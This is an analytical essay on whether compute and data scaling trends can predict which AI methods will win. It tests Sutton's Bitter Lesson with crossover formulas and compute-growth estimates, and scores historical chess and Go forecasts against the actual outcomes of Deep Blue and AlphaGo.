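# Can compute and data trends predict which AI methods will win?

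## What the compute-scaling view predicts, and how to test it

Supporters of the compute-scaling view hold that as computing power and data grow, artificial intelligence (AI) methods that can use more of both will eventually beat methods that rely on knowledge their designers put in by hand. The view now shapes how AI companies spend very large sums. Most of the debate over it has been about past contests between methods. Whether it can predict the winners of contests still open is a separate question, and a fair test of that takes some preparation.

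*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Training* adjusts a system's internal numbers so that its output fits examples or earns rewards. *Built-in knowledge* is any structure or fact that designers put into a system so that it doesn't have to learn or search for it, such as the value of a rook in a chess program. An *ex-ante forecast* is a prediction recorded before the outcome is known, unlike an explanation given afterwards.

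### Sutton's argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known statement of the view, Richard Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton is known for his work on *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its own actions.

His evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he condenses it into four observations. First, researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. Second, this always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher. Third, the gains level off in the long run, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress. Fourth, the breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which is to scale up computation through search and learning. Search means trying many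 possible moves or solutions and keeping the best, and learning means fitting the system to data or experience. Few people dispute the first two observations. The forecast depends on the other two, the plateau and the eventual breakthrough.

Sutton's "ultimate reason" for this view is Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, or more broadly the exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. He says researchers mostly plan as if their compute were constant, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But compute keeps growing, and work that can't use the extra compute loses its value as more becomes available. Researchers could in principle add human knowledge and also develop methods that use more compute. Sutton thinks that in practice they don't, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other,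 and because hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it worse at using compute. He would have designers build in only what he calls meta-methods, which are procedures that let the machine discover structure itself.

Sutton's essay leaves a lot open as a forecast. It gives no dates. The closest it comes is the remark that massively more compute arrives "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project", which sounds like five years or so, yet by Sutton's own account Go repeated the pattern of chess 20 years later. The essay also gives no measure of how general a method is and no rule for choosing between two methods that both scale. The lack of a rule has become a bigger problem because nearly every serious contender now scales. For example, the essay doesn't help a laboratory decide how to divide its compute between predicting more text and more reinforcement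 learning. Many readers took language models for the best confirmation of the lesson, but Sutton himself has since questioned whether they are an instance of it at all.

### The crossover calculation

With some numbers in it, the argument becomes testable. As compute grows, the error of a learning system often falls along a smooth curve. A *scaling law* is a formula that researchers fit to such a curve, and the simplest kind is

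error = a · C^(−b)

Here C is compute, a is the error at C = 1, and b, the *exponent*, sets how fast the error falls as compute grows. Doubling the compute cuts the error by about 3.4% if b = 0.05 and by about 6.7% if b = 0.10.

For language models, this error is usually the *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. (Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale.) In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text, and notes that it does not depend on later reinforcement learning. He says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after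 pretraining. A scaling law for loss is therefore useful for forecasting, but it covers only one stage of a modern system's training.

Now take two methods. Method A is full of built-in knowledge and has constants a1 and b1. Method B is more general and has a2 and b2. B starts out worse (a2 > a1) but improves faster (b2 > b1). The *crossover point* C* is the amount of compute at which the two errors are equal:

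a1 · C*^(−b1) = a2 · C*^(−b2)

C*^(b2−b1) = a2/a1

C* = (a2/a1)^(1/(b2−b1))

If C = 1 stands for today's budget and budgets grow by a factor g each year, the wait in years is the logarithm of C* divided by the logarithm of g:

T = ln(a2/a1) / ((b2−b1) · ln g)

For illustration, suppose A has a = 2 and b = 0.05, and B has a = 4 and b = 0.10, so that today B makes twice A's error. The starting errors differ by a factor of 2 and the exponents by 0.05, so C* = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million times today's compute. If budgets grow 4.1 times a year, B catches up in 9.8 years. If they grow 1.4 times a year, roughly the pace of Moore's law, B takes 41 years.

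Halfway along, after compute has grown a thousandfold, which takes nearly five years at the faster rate, B's error is still 41% above A's. A researcher who compared the two methods then would have good reason to publish with A. This is the short-term benefit that Sutton attributes to built-in knowledge.

The answer is also very sensitive to the exponents:

| B's exponent | Compute at the crossover, in today's budgets | Years at 4.1× a year | Years at 1.4× a year | Error of both methods at the crossover |
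|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | about 20,000 | 7.0 | 29 | 1.22 |
| 0.10 | about 1 million | 9.8 | 41 | 1.00 |
| 0.08 | about 11 billion | 16.4 | 69 | 0.63 |

A change of two hundredths in one exponent moves the date by years, because the formula divides by the small difference between the exponents. The date also depends on the starting errors. If B started at 3 instead of 4, the wait would be 5.7 years instead of 9.8, and if it started at 5, the wait would be 13.0 years. Anyone who estimates these constants from small experiments and then extends the curves a millionfold will probably miss the date by a wide margin.

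B eventually wins in every row of the table, so knowing that B has the larger exponent is enough to predict the winner. Predicting the year also requires knowing the size of the gap between the exponents, the ratio of the starting errors and the growth rate of compute. This is the best reason to expect the compute-scaling view to be better at predicting which method will win than when.

Sutton's plateau is a stronger assumption than the formula needs. In the example, method A keeps improving, but too slowly to stay ahead of B. If A instead stopped improving at an error of about 1.41, its level after the thousandfold increase, B would pass it at about 33,000 times today's compute, after 7.4 years.

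In a real contest, A's designers would also keep improving its *algorithmic efficiency* over the decade, reducing the compute it needs to reach a fixed level of performance. A tenfold gain for A alone would delay the crossover in the example by 1.6 years, to ten million times today's compute. Some gains are harder to fit into the formula because they grow with the compute used. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of such a *scale-dependent improvement*, which saves almost no compute in a small training run but three quarters of it in a large one.

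### How fast compute grows

The growth rate g is hard to extrapolate because it has changed sharply. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010, in line with Moore's law, and about every 6 months after that. The million-fold crossover in the example takes 20 doublings. A forecaster in 2009 who extended the trend of the previous half-century would have put it more than 30 years away, but at the pace that followed, it was less than ten years away.

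Estimates of the doubling time still varied widely after the acceleration had become visible. Sevilla and colleagues list two earlier analyses. Amodei and Hernandez (2018) used 15 systems and found a doubling time of 3.4 months, while Lyzhov (2021) found one of more than two years for the period from 2018 to 2020. The 20 doublings would take under six years at the first rate and more than 40 at the second. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples and to fitting one trend where there may have been two, since a few companies began training systems far larger than everyone else's in late 2015. They are not confident that the systems should be divided this way.

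The research group Epoch AI is the usual source for the current growth rate. In the November 2026 update of *Trends in AI*, it estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (those trained with the most compute at the time) has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The worked example's factor of 4.1 is near the bottom of that interval. It is also within the range of 4 to 5 that Epoch AI recommended in 2024 as a baseline for future annual growth, before accounting for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

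Which growth rate belongs in the formula depends on what the forecaster thinks will pay for the compute:

| What grows | Growth per year | Years to a million-fold crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per chip under Moore's law, as the example rounds it | 1.4× | 41 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 35 |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 15 |
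| Training compute of AI models, since 2010 | 4.4× | 9.4 |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 8.6 |

Compute has grown as Sutton expected, but he derived that growth from falling cost, whereas Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending and less to better hardware. In the example, falling cost alone would put the crossover about 35 years away, and adding rising budgets brings it within nine. But spending has limits that chip improvement may not share. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5 times a year. If that continued for the 8.6 years in the table, a training run would cost about 50,000 times what it costs today. Waiting for a million-fold crossover is therefore reasonable when a method is being developed on a university laboratory's budget and large companies might later adopt it, but highly unrealistic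 when the method already uses a frontier budget.

Nearer-term limits could also slow growth. Training runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make poor economic sense, a limit that frontier systems would reach around 2027. If runs stop getting longer, the annual growth factor falls from 5 to about 3.6, which moves the example's crossover from 8.6 years to 10.9. Developers could make up the difference with more chips. But the leading companies have also grown by taking a rising share of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI expects that once that share is large, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production.

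Outsiders also mostly have to estimate these quantities. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The remaining Claude models may have used more than 10^26. Still, if several frontier models used a fifth of the record or less, the growth of the largest runs is an uncertain guide to the compute behind the best systems.

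### Objections to the view as a forecast

Sutton's critics mostly accept that compute mattered in his examples, but they dispute that those examples support a rule for predicting which methods will win.

The view's obvious weakness is its reliance on hindsight. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in rough notes that he offers as a non-expert outsider, asks whether Sutton's "ultimately" means 5 years, 20 or 100. Even if Sutton is right, he says, a researcher still does not know whether to back domain knowledge, computation or a mixture over the next five to ten years. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero, a much purer case of learning from compute, taught itself chess by playing against itself. Nielsen guesses, though he says he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep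 Blue if anyone had tried it in 1997. If he is right, 1997 lay to the left of the formula's crossover point.

*Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Li, 2022) summarizes a harsher criticism from the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári. He calls the claim that more data and less structure wins a fallacy, because the history behind it is too short. He thinks the real bitter lesson is that nobody can predict what will work, so the field should pursue a range of approaches.

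Defenders can point to an outcome that came after the essay. In 2019 Sutton praised modern vision systems for building in little beyond certain invariances and convolution, a design that applies the same small filter at every position in an image. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that convolutional networks have since largely given way to methods with even weaker built-in structure. These include a version of the *transformer*, the neural network design behind most language models since 2018, which processes all parts of an input in parallel. Sutton's principle pointed in that direction when it was not a safe consensus. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply published within about a week of the essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks reported that designs specialised for the task were "much more in vogue" at a National Academy workshop held around that time. Sutton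 gets credit only for the direction, because he named neither the successor nor a year.

A related complaint is that people decide which methods count as "general" only after they know which one won. Nielsen observes that nobody used deep learning to build pocket calculators or operating systems, which run on explicit procedures that people devised. (Language models can now write such software, so the calculator is the better example.) He thinks the reply that calculators are not AI defines the problem away, because it reserves the name "AI" for problems that are hard to solve with hand-designed methods. He would count all computational problems, and then for every success like AlphaZero there is a case like factoring large integers, where human insight into algorithms has achieved far more than Moore's law.

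The essay offers a partial answer. Sutton's criterion for a powerful method is that it keeps improving as compute becomes very great, and researchers can measure this beforehand, at least over the range of compute available to them. Forecasters would then compare methods by their scaling exponents rather than their generality. The claim also needs a narrower scope. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who says the lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Forecasters can apply this limit in advance by asking whether anyone can write the relevant knowledge down as equations. In physics, they often can. Nielsen also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who reports that some problems in lattice field theory are nearly hopeless for standard deep learning but become tractable once designers enforce the known symmetries. Cranmer suspects that learning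 without those symmetries takes vastly more data and compute, perhaps exponentially more. Standard deep learning may still catch up in principle, but the compute required could exceed any budget.

The winning methods also contain a lot of built-in human knowledge, which complicates the compute-scaling view. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions per second, but it judged them with about 8,000 features, many of them based on expert understanding of chess. One feature adjusted the value of a rook standing behind a pawn that could capture another pawn, and the program's designers considered it critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen concludes that Deep Blue was a hybrid. Brooks makes the same point about vision. People designed convolution so that a network would recognise an object anywhere in the frame, and making the network learn this from scratch would require many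 orders of magnitude more computation. People also label the training images, choose the network's design and plan its training. In Brooks's view, the human ingenuity has only moved to a different place, and it is "sleight of hand" not to count it.

Sutton had already conceded that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, so a hybrid chess program's win in 1997 does not contradict him. His view requires that the hybrid approach lose later, and in chess it did. AlphaZero began with the rules of the game and no hand-made features, and Nielsen himself counts it in Sutton's favour. The first reader to comment under Brooks's reply also took a middle position. The commenter argued that learned filters beat hand-designed ones in computer vision, but that the best systems will always combine some engineered knowledge with brute force, because designers can encode some constraints but must leave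 others to the training examples.

Theory supports the commenter, because a system that learns must go beyond the examples it has seen, and logic alone does not determine how. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) restates a consequence that mathematicians know from the "no free lunch" theorems. Learning is impossible without some prior assumption about the data, so no method can win with nothing built in. The compute-scaling view is tenable only as the comparative claim that leading systems contain less built-in knowledge as compute grows. Even this can be hard to judge, because how much a piece of built-in knowledge helps depends on the data. Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, gives the example of convolution, which exploits the fact that neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually related. In a QR code they often aren't, and the same assumption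 is a hindrance. There is also no agreed scale for adding up the pieces of built-in knowledge in a system.

Brooks's remaining objection concerns cost. He wrote in 2019 that Moore's law was slowing, with some computer architects reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty, and that training was already becoming too expensive for individuals and even for large university departments. He called this unsustainable. Nielsen also expected Moore's law to weaken, but guessed that specialised chips and denser manufacture would still increase compute per unit of cost by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades. Hardware trends so far fit Nielsen's guess better. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, though the comparison is loose because Brooks's figure was for computation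 per chip. Brooks was right about who could afford the training, and right to demand that the total cost be counted, because the year in which one method overtakes another can depend on whether they are compared by FLOP or by money.

### Four questions for every forecast

These objections do not refute the view, but because of them it needs more than one grade. A forecaster can be right about which method wins and very wrong about the year, so the four questions below treat the parts of a forecast separately.

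1. **Did the forecaster name the right method?** The prediction has to rank one method above its rivals, in terms specific enough that it could have lost. "General methods will win" does not qualify if any winner would afterwards have counted as general.

2. **Did the forecaster name the right date?** A date can be a year or a range of years, or an amount of compute together with a growth rate. "Eventually" earns nothing here, however right it turns out to be about the method.

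3. **Did the forecaster name the right level of performance?** Overtaking a rival and being good enough for some purpose are different events. In the worked example the two methods meet at an error of 1.22, 1.00 or 0.63, depending on B's exponent, and a user who needs an error below 0.7 would still be waiting after two of those three crossovers.

4. **Did the forecaster name the right cause?** Compute and data rarely grow while everything else stands still. Walton blames a misreading of Sutton, by readers or by Sutton himself, for the popular slogan that scale is all you need, and objects that scale alone cannot explain recent progress, since newer small models often outperform older and larger ones. If a better algorithm did most of the work, a correct prediction that rested on compute was partly luck. The same goes for somebody who expected cheaper chips to supply the compute when larger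 budgets supplied most of it: that forecaster gets credit for the method and little for the cause.

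## Chess and Go: forecasts from faster search

Chess gave forecasters unusually good data. Programs played rated games, so programmers could measure how much a faster computer raised a program's rating. By the early 1980s, they could estimate when a machine would beat the world champion. Machines took almost twenty years longer to reach that level in Go, an East Asian game in which two players surround territory with stones on a 19-by-19 grid. The most detailed forecast for Go was close on the date but wrong about the method.

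### Searching the game tree

A chess program looks ahead by building a *game tree*. It lists every legal move in the current position, then every reply to each move, and so on. A single move by one side is a *ply*, and the number of plies the program looks ahead is its *search depth*. The *branching factor* is the number of moves available in a typical position, about 38 in chess. At the end of each sequence of moves, an *evaluation function* scores the position with a formula that adds up the pieces and features such as pawn structure. The program then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move, to score each move it could make now.

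With a branching factor of 38, looking 12 plies ahead in chess produces 38^12 positions, or about 10^19. Programs therefore use *alpha-beta pruning*, which abandons a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than a move already examined. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, explains in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that this cuts the effective branching factor to about its square root. The factor of 38 falls to about six, and a 12-ply search examines 38^6 positions, or about 3 billion. At its sustained speed of 200 million positions per second, Deep Blue could examine that many in 15 seconds.

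Each further ply then takes about six times as much compute. Programmers found similar factors in practice. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) also gives a factor of six, and *A Short History of Computer Chess* gives five. Gillogly, who wrote the early program TECH, needed 25 times the speed for two more plies, or five times per ply.

### From added plies to a date

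Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured how much an extra ply of search improved a chess program's play. He and Joe Condon had built Belle, a machine that could only play chess and that by 1980 examined 160,000 positions per second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Thompson made Belle play against copies of itself that differed only in search depth. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) summarizes the results. In the experiment published in 1982, each depth from 3 to 8 plies played 20 games against the next one, and an extra ply added 246 rating points on average. In a larger experiment, published with Condon in 1983, every depth from 4 to 9 plies played every other, and the gain was 217 points. On the Elo scale that chess uses, a player who is 200 points stronger should score about 76%.

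With those two quantities, a forecaster can turn a rating gap into a date:

years = (rating gap / points per ply) · ln(cost of a ply) / ln(yearly growth in speed)

Belle passed a rating of 2200 in 1983. The best human rating was about 2900 on the American scale, by the figures that Hsu and colleagues used in 1990, so the gap was about 700 points. Suppose that each ply costs six times the compute and that speed doubles every 20 months, as it did under Moore's law:

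| Rating points per ply | Plies needed | Extra speed needed | Years | Date, from 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 | 2.8 | 160× | 12 | 1995 |
| 217 | 3.2 | 320× | 14 | 1997 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 530× | 15 | 1998 |
| 150 | 4.7 | 4,300× | 20 | 2003 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 280,000× | 30 | 2013 |

These dates were reconstructed afterward, so their match with 1997 doesn't show that anyone foresaw it. But Thompson recalled in 2005 that his rough calculations in the early 1980s had put world-class play at a search depth of about 12 or 13 plies. Deep Blue typically searched 12 plies in all variations, and further in selected lines.

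The calculation is more reliable than the crossover formula for two competing methods because it follows one method to a fixed target a few hundredfold away, whereas the crossover example compared two curves over a millionfold range. It still assumes that each extra ply adds roughly the same playing strength, which Thompson's data could not establish. If one program scores 15 points out of 20 against another, the best estimate of the gap is about 190 rating points, but the 95% interval runs from about 40 to about 480. Heinz concluded that none of the early self-play experiments had enough games to measure the differences reliably, and that a test for diminishing returns would need at least 1,000 games per match.

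He then ran such a test with Fritz 6, a strong commercial program, playing 17,150 games at depths from 5 to 12 plies. As both sides searched deeper, the side with the deeper search won a smaller share of the games, and more games were drawn. The test showed that returns did diminish, but it came three years after Deep Blue had won.

Deep Blue was 1,250 times as fast as Belle, about four times the speed required in the 217-point row. But speed had also grown faster than the assumed rate, partly because IBM ran 480 chess processors in parallel, so the two errors roughly cancelled.

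### The chess predictions scored against 1997

The most famous prediction came in 1957, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reprints their reasoning. They relied on the pace of research into *heuristic* programs, which solve problems with rules of thumb like those people use, and not on measured search depth. They admitted that successful examples were still very few. Simon never recanted, and in Rapaport and Simon's email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

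David Levy, a chess master who wrote widely on computer chess, made some forecasts that were too early and others that were too late. In the early 1970s he thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, but by 1979 he was sure one would come, as Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* recounts. In 1986 he charted the ratings of the best programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the trend to predict a computer champion in 1994. In 1989, in a poll of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the World Computer Chess Championship, he guessed 2014. The newsgroup discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993) relays both the chart and the poll.

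| Forecast | Basis | Year given | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Progress in heuristic programs | by 1967 | 30 years early |
| Levy, 1986 | Ratings extended along a chart | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Hsu, 1989 | Answer to the poll | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Levy, 1989 | Answer to the poll | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Poll average, 1989 | 43 respondents, leaving out "never" | 2005 | 8 years late |
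| Hsu and colleagues, 1990 | Rating points per ply | "perhaps as soon as 1992" | 5 years early |
| Robert Hyatt, 1993 | Gaps in programs' chess knowledge | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

The two forecasts that extended a measured trend missed by three and five years. Expert judgment did worse on average, although Whitley reads the poll's median as about 2000, which was as close as the forecast from Levy's chart. In 1984, a panel of experts still could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

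The 1990 forecast was the most explicit. Hsu and his colleagues had built Deep Thought, which examined 750,000 positions per second and played at a rating of just over 2600. They planned a successor at least 1,000 times as fast. If each extra ply takes six times the compute and adds 200 points, a thousandfold speedup adds 3.9 plies, or about 770 points. They estimated a gain of about 800, which would put the machine at 3400, some 500 points above Kasparov's record. They based that rating on the assumption that the observed relation would hold, and expected speed alone to be enough for a serious challenge.

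Building the machine took longer than planned. According to Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, full-scale work on the new chip began only in 1992, and the first version was ready in 1995. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov by 4–2 in February 1996 and won the rematch by 3½–2½ in May 1997. It never sustained the planned billion positions per second, but its actual speed of 200 million was still about 270 times Deep Thought's. At 200 rating points per ply, that increase should have produced a rating of about 3200. The narrow win over Kasparov suggests a rating nearer 2900, or about half the expected gain. Six games are weak evidence, but Levy (1997), reviewing two decades of predictions just after the match, also placed Deep Blue only among the world's top four players.

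Part of Deep Blue's gain from 1996 to 1997 also had little to do with speed. In *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, Simon and Seirawan (1997) note that its speed only doubled between the two matches, which adds about half a ply of search depth, yet grandmasters noticed a qualitative change in its play. They credit added chess knowledge for most of the improvement. Simon had a stake in that conclusion because he had backed heuristic programs since the 1950s, but the small gain in depth supports it.

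The Deep Blue team was therefore right about the method, slightly off on the date, far off on the level and partly right about the cause. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, offers a different calculation, in which chess machines reached championship strength at about 3% of the human brain's processing power. He published it after the match, so it is treated here as an explanation and not scored as a forecast.

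### What advocates of chess knowledge expected

Hsu and colleagues divide early chess programmers into an emulation camp, who wanted machines to play as people do, and an engineering camp, who wanted machines to calculate. The emulators favored *selective search*, in which a program follows only the few lines that a human expert would consider sensible. The most eminent of them was Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion. According to ChessBase's *Ken Thompson Moscow Adventures 2*, Botvinnik's team was still trying to cut the search tree drastically with criteria he had defined when Thompson visited Moscow in 1982.

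The case for relying on chess knowledge over search was reasonable. A grandmaster examines very few positions and still plays far better than a beginner who examines the same number, so knowledge can clearly substitute for search. But that knowledge was hard to write down. In Hsu's account, selective search kept programs at the level of an average tournament player until the late 1970s. Chess 4.x, a program from Northwestern University, then switched to searching every move. Its developers thought it played at about 1400 to 1600. When they moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament among players rated 1800 to 2000.

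By 1990 hardly anyone thought selective search would win by itself, but some still argued that calculation would stall just below the champion's level. Kasparov told the Deep Thought team that a billion positions per second might defeat ordinary grandmasters, but not him or his rival Anatoly Karpov. Hyatt, who competed with his program Cray Blitz, moved his estimate of when a machine would beat the champion from 2000 to between 2010 and 2020 after studying one type of pawn. In some positions a passed pawn without support wins the game, and in others it ties up the pieces that must defend it. Hyatt could usually tell which kind of position he had, but his program could not, because the answer lay beyond its search depth. He was right about this weakness, but he wrongly thought a machine had to fix it before it could beat Kasparov.

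The engineers also underestimated the search speed required. In John Horgan's interview *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, three weeks after the 1996 defeat, Murray Campbell of IBM said that nobody in the mid-1950s would have guessed it took 100 million positions per second to approach the champion. His colleague Joseph Hoane said that attempts to mimic human judgment had "failed miserably". Deep Thought was an exception that anticipated later developments. Its programmers chose the evaluation features, but the program automatically set the weights of about 120 of them by comparing its choices with the moves in 900 master games.

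### Hsu's plan for Go

Go looked much harder than chess. After one move by each side, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has about 130,000. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at Go, a remark quoted in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022).

Ten years later, when the best Go programs still lost to good amateurs, Hsu predicted in *Cracking Go* that a machine could play at world-champion strength within another ten years. He expected it to use the same brute-force search as Deep Blue. By his account, all the leading Go programmers belittled that approach, much as chess programmers had 40 years earlier.

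A Go player has about 200 moves to choose from, and Hsu estimated that a 12-ply search with Deep Blue's methods would need a machine about a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He proposed to avoid this with *null-move pruning*, in which the program first tries a pass for the side to move. If that side is still well ahead after a shallow search, the program abandons the line, since a real move would presumably be at least as good. Combined with alpha-beta pruning, this reduces the branching factor to about its fourth root, which is 3.8 per ply for Go, compared with about six for Deep Blue in chess. A machine no faster than Deep Blue could then search 12 plies of Go. Null-move pruning is even safer in Go than in chess, because Go players are allowed to pass.

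Evaluation was a bigger obstacle. A Go position can't be scored by counting stones, because some stones are doomed to capture. Hsu estimated that settling the fate of one group takes a search of between 1,000 and 1 million positions. A typical game has more than ten such groups, and they affect each other. In the worst case, the numbers of positions multiply, and the search would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. But most fights stay within a small part of the board. A program could store the result of a local fight with a map of the points it depends on, and reuse the result until a stone is played on one of those points. Hsu thought it "conceivable" that this would bring a full evaluation back down to between 1,000 and 1 million positions.

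Faster hardware would provide the extra computation. A single modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, several hundred chips working together would add another factor of 100, and ten years of Moore's law would add another 100. Together these would make the search a million times as fast, at more than 100 trillion positions per second, which is just enough for the upper estimate for evaluation. Hsu's gut feeling was that a trillion positions per second would be enough. That is 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, which allows only about 5,000 positions per evaluation, near the bottom of his range.

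The pruning and hardware estimates extended engineers' existing measurements, but the storage scheme had no similar evidence behind it. In chess, a similar method had shrunk the tree by a factor of three or four but slowed the program by the same factor, cancelling the gain. Hsu's forecast depended on the scheme working far better in Go.

A rival method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, was already improving. Programmers introduced it to Go in 2006. The program plays out many partly random games from the current position, records how often each move leads to a win, and concentrates later playouts on the moves that do well. It needs no hand-written evaluation. Scientific American reported in 2007 that a new algorithm could beat strong human players. In *Go-bot, Go* (2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto expected this kind of randomized search to master the game eventually. Rémi Coulom, whose program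 Crazy Stone was among the strongest, guessed in 2014 that this would take about ten more years.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* noted after the first match that many people had expected such a win to take at least another decade. The Go programmer David Fotland called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented".

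AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search guided by two neural networks. A *policy network* learned which moves deserved attention, first from millions of positions in human games and then from self-play. A *value network* estimated from the position alone which side would win. Because move selection and evaluation were so much better, AlphaGo could examine few positions. By DeepMind's account, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

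AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, learned without human games, starting from the rules and random play. It trained a single network to predict the moves that its own search preferred and the eventual winner. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Search still mattered a great deal. DeepMind gave the network an Elo rating of about 3,050 when it played without looking ahead, and the full program a rating of more than 5,100.

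However, Thompson, Ge and Manso estimate that the version of AlphaGo that played Lee used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, with about 75 times as many processors, each about 100 times better. They had to convert very different chips into a common unit, and they think the figure is probably an underestimate. AlphaGo also examined thousands of times fewer positions, so it did at least several million times as much calculation on each one. Hsu's trillion-position machine would have been 5,000 times as fast as Deep Blue, so he was roughly right about the scale of the hardware but wrong about what it would do.

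On the four questions, Hsu's forecast did well on the date, with more than a year to spare, and on the level of play, but it was wrong about the method. Faster hardware contributed to the outcome, but none of the techniques he relied on to make brute force work in Go decided it.

The credit the compute-scaling view deserves depends on how broadly it is stated. In 2007 a forecaster could choose among programs full of hand-written Go knowledge, Hsu's brute force and Monte Carlo tree search. Applying the view, the forecaster would have correctly ruled out the hand-written programs, at a time when brute force was unpopular among leading Go programmers. But the view would not have helped the forecaster choose between the other two, since both could use more compute, or identify learned evaluation as the decisive addition. Sutton's formula of "search and learning" fits AlphaGo well, but he published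 it three years after the match.

AlphaGo Zero is better evidence for the view because it learned without human examples and became stronger. Yet it played on four of Google's specialized TPU chips, while the version that beat Lee used 48. Its advantage in play therefore came mostly from better training and a better network.

### How much of the progress compute explains

To put a number on the role of hardware, Neil Thompson and colleagues collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. They fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute, so the slope gives the gain from each tenfold increase:

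| Field | Observations | Gain per tenfold compute | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1957–2019 | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go, since 1990 | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| BP's offshore oil drilling | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

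The chess slope agrees well with what engineers already believed. While planning Deep Blue, the IBM team assumed a gain of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed. The 1990 rule of 200 points per ply, with each ply taking six times the compute, works out to about 257 points per tenfold increase.

The last column gives the share of the differences between systems that tracks compute, not the share of progress that compute caused. Programmers improved their algorithms while computers became faster, so fitting a line to compute alone attributes to compute the effects of everything that improved alongside it. The paper cites a study which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single desktop processor from 1994, years before Deep Blue did so with far more hardware. The "unexplained" share of 12% therefore badly understates how much better algorithms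 contributed.

Thompson and colleagues give two reasons to think that more compute caused the gains in performance. Engineers in these fields run experiments in which more compute improves results, and owners would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on machines that didn't help. Both arguments show that compute mattered, but they don't separate its contribution from that of better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues themselves credit computing power together with the algorithm changes needed to use it.

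The data are also uneven. About 200 papers on protein prediction yielded only five usable estimates of compute. The oil result comes from one company, because the researchers dropped three others for sparse or implausible data. For chess, they measured compute in positions per second, which leaves out any extra calculation used to judge each position.

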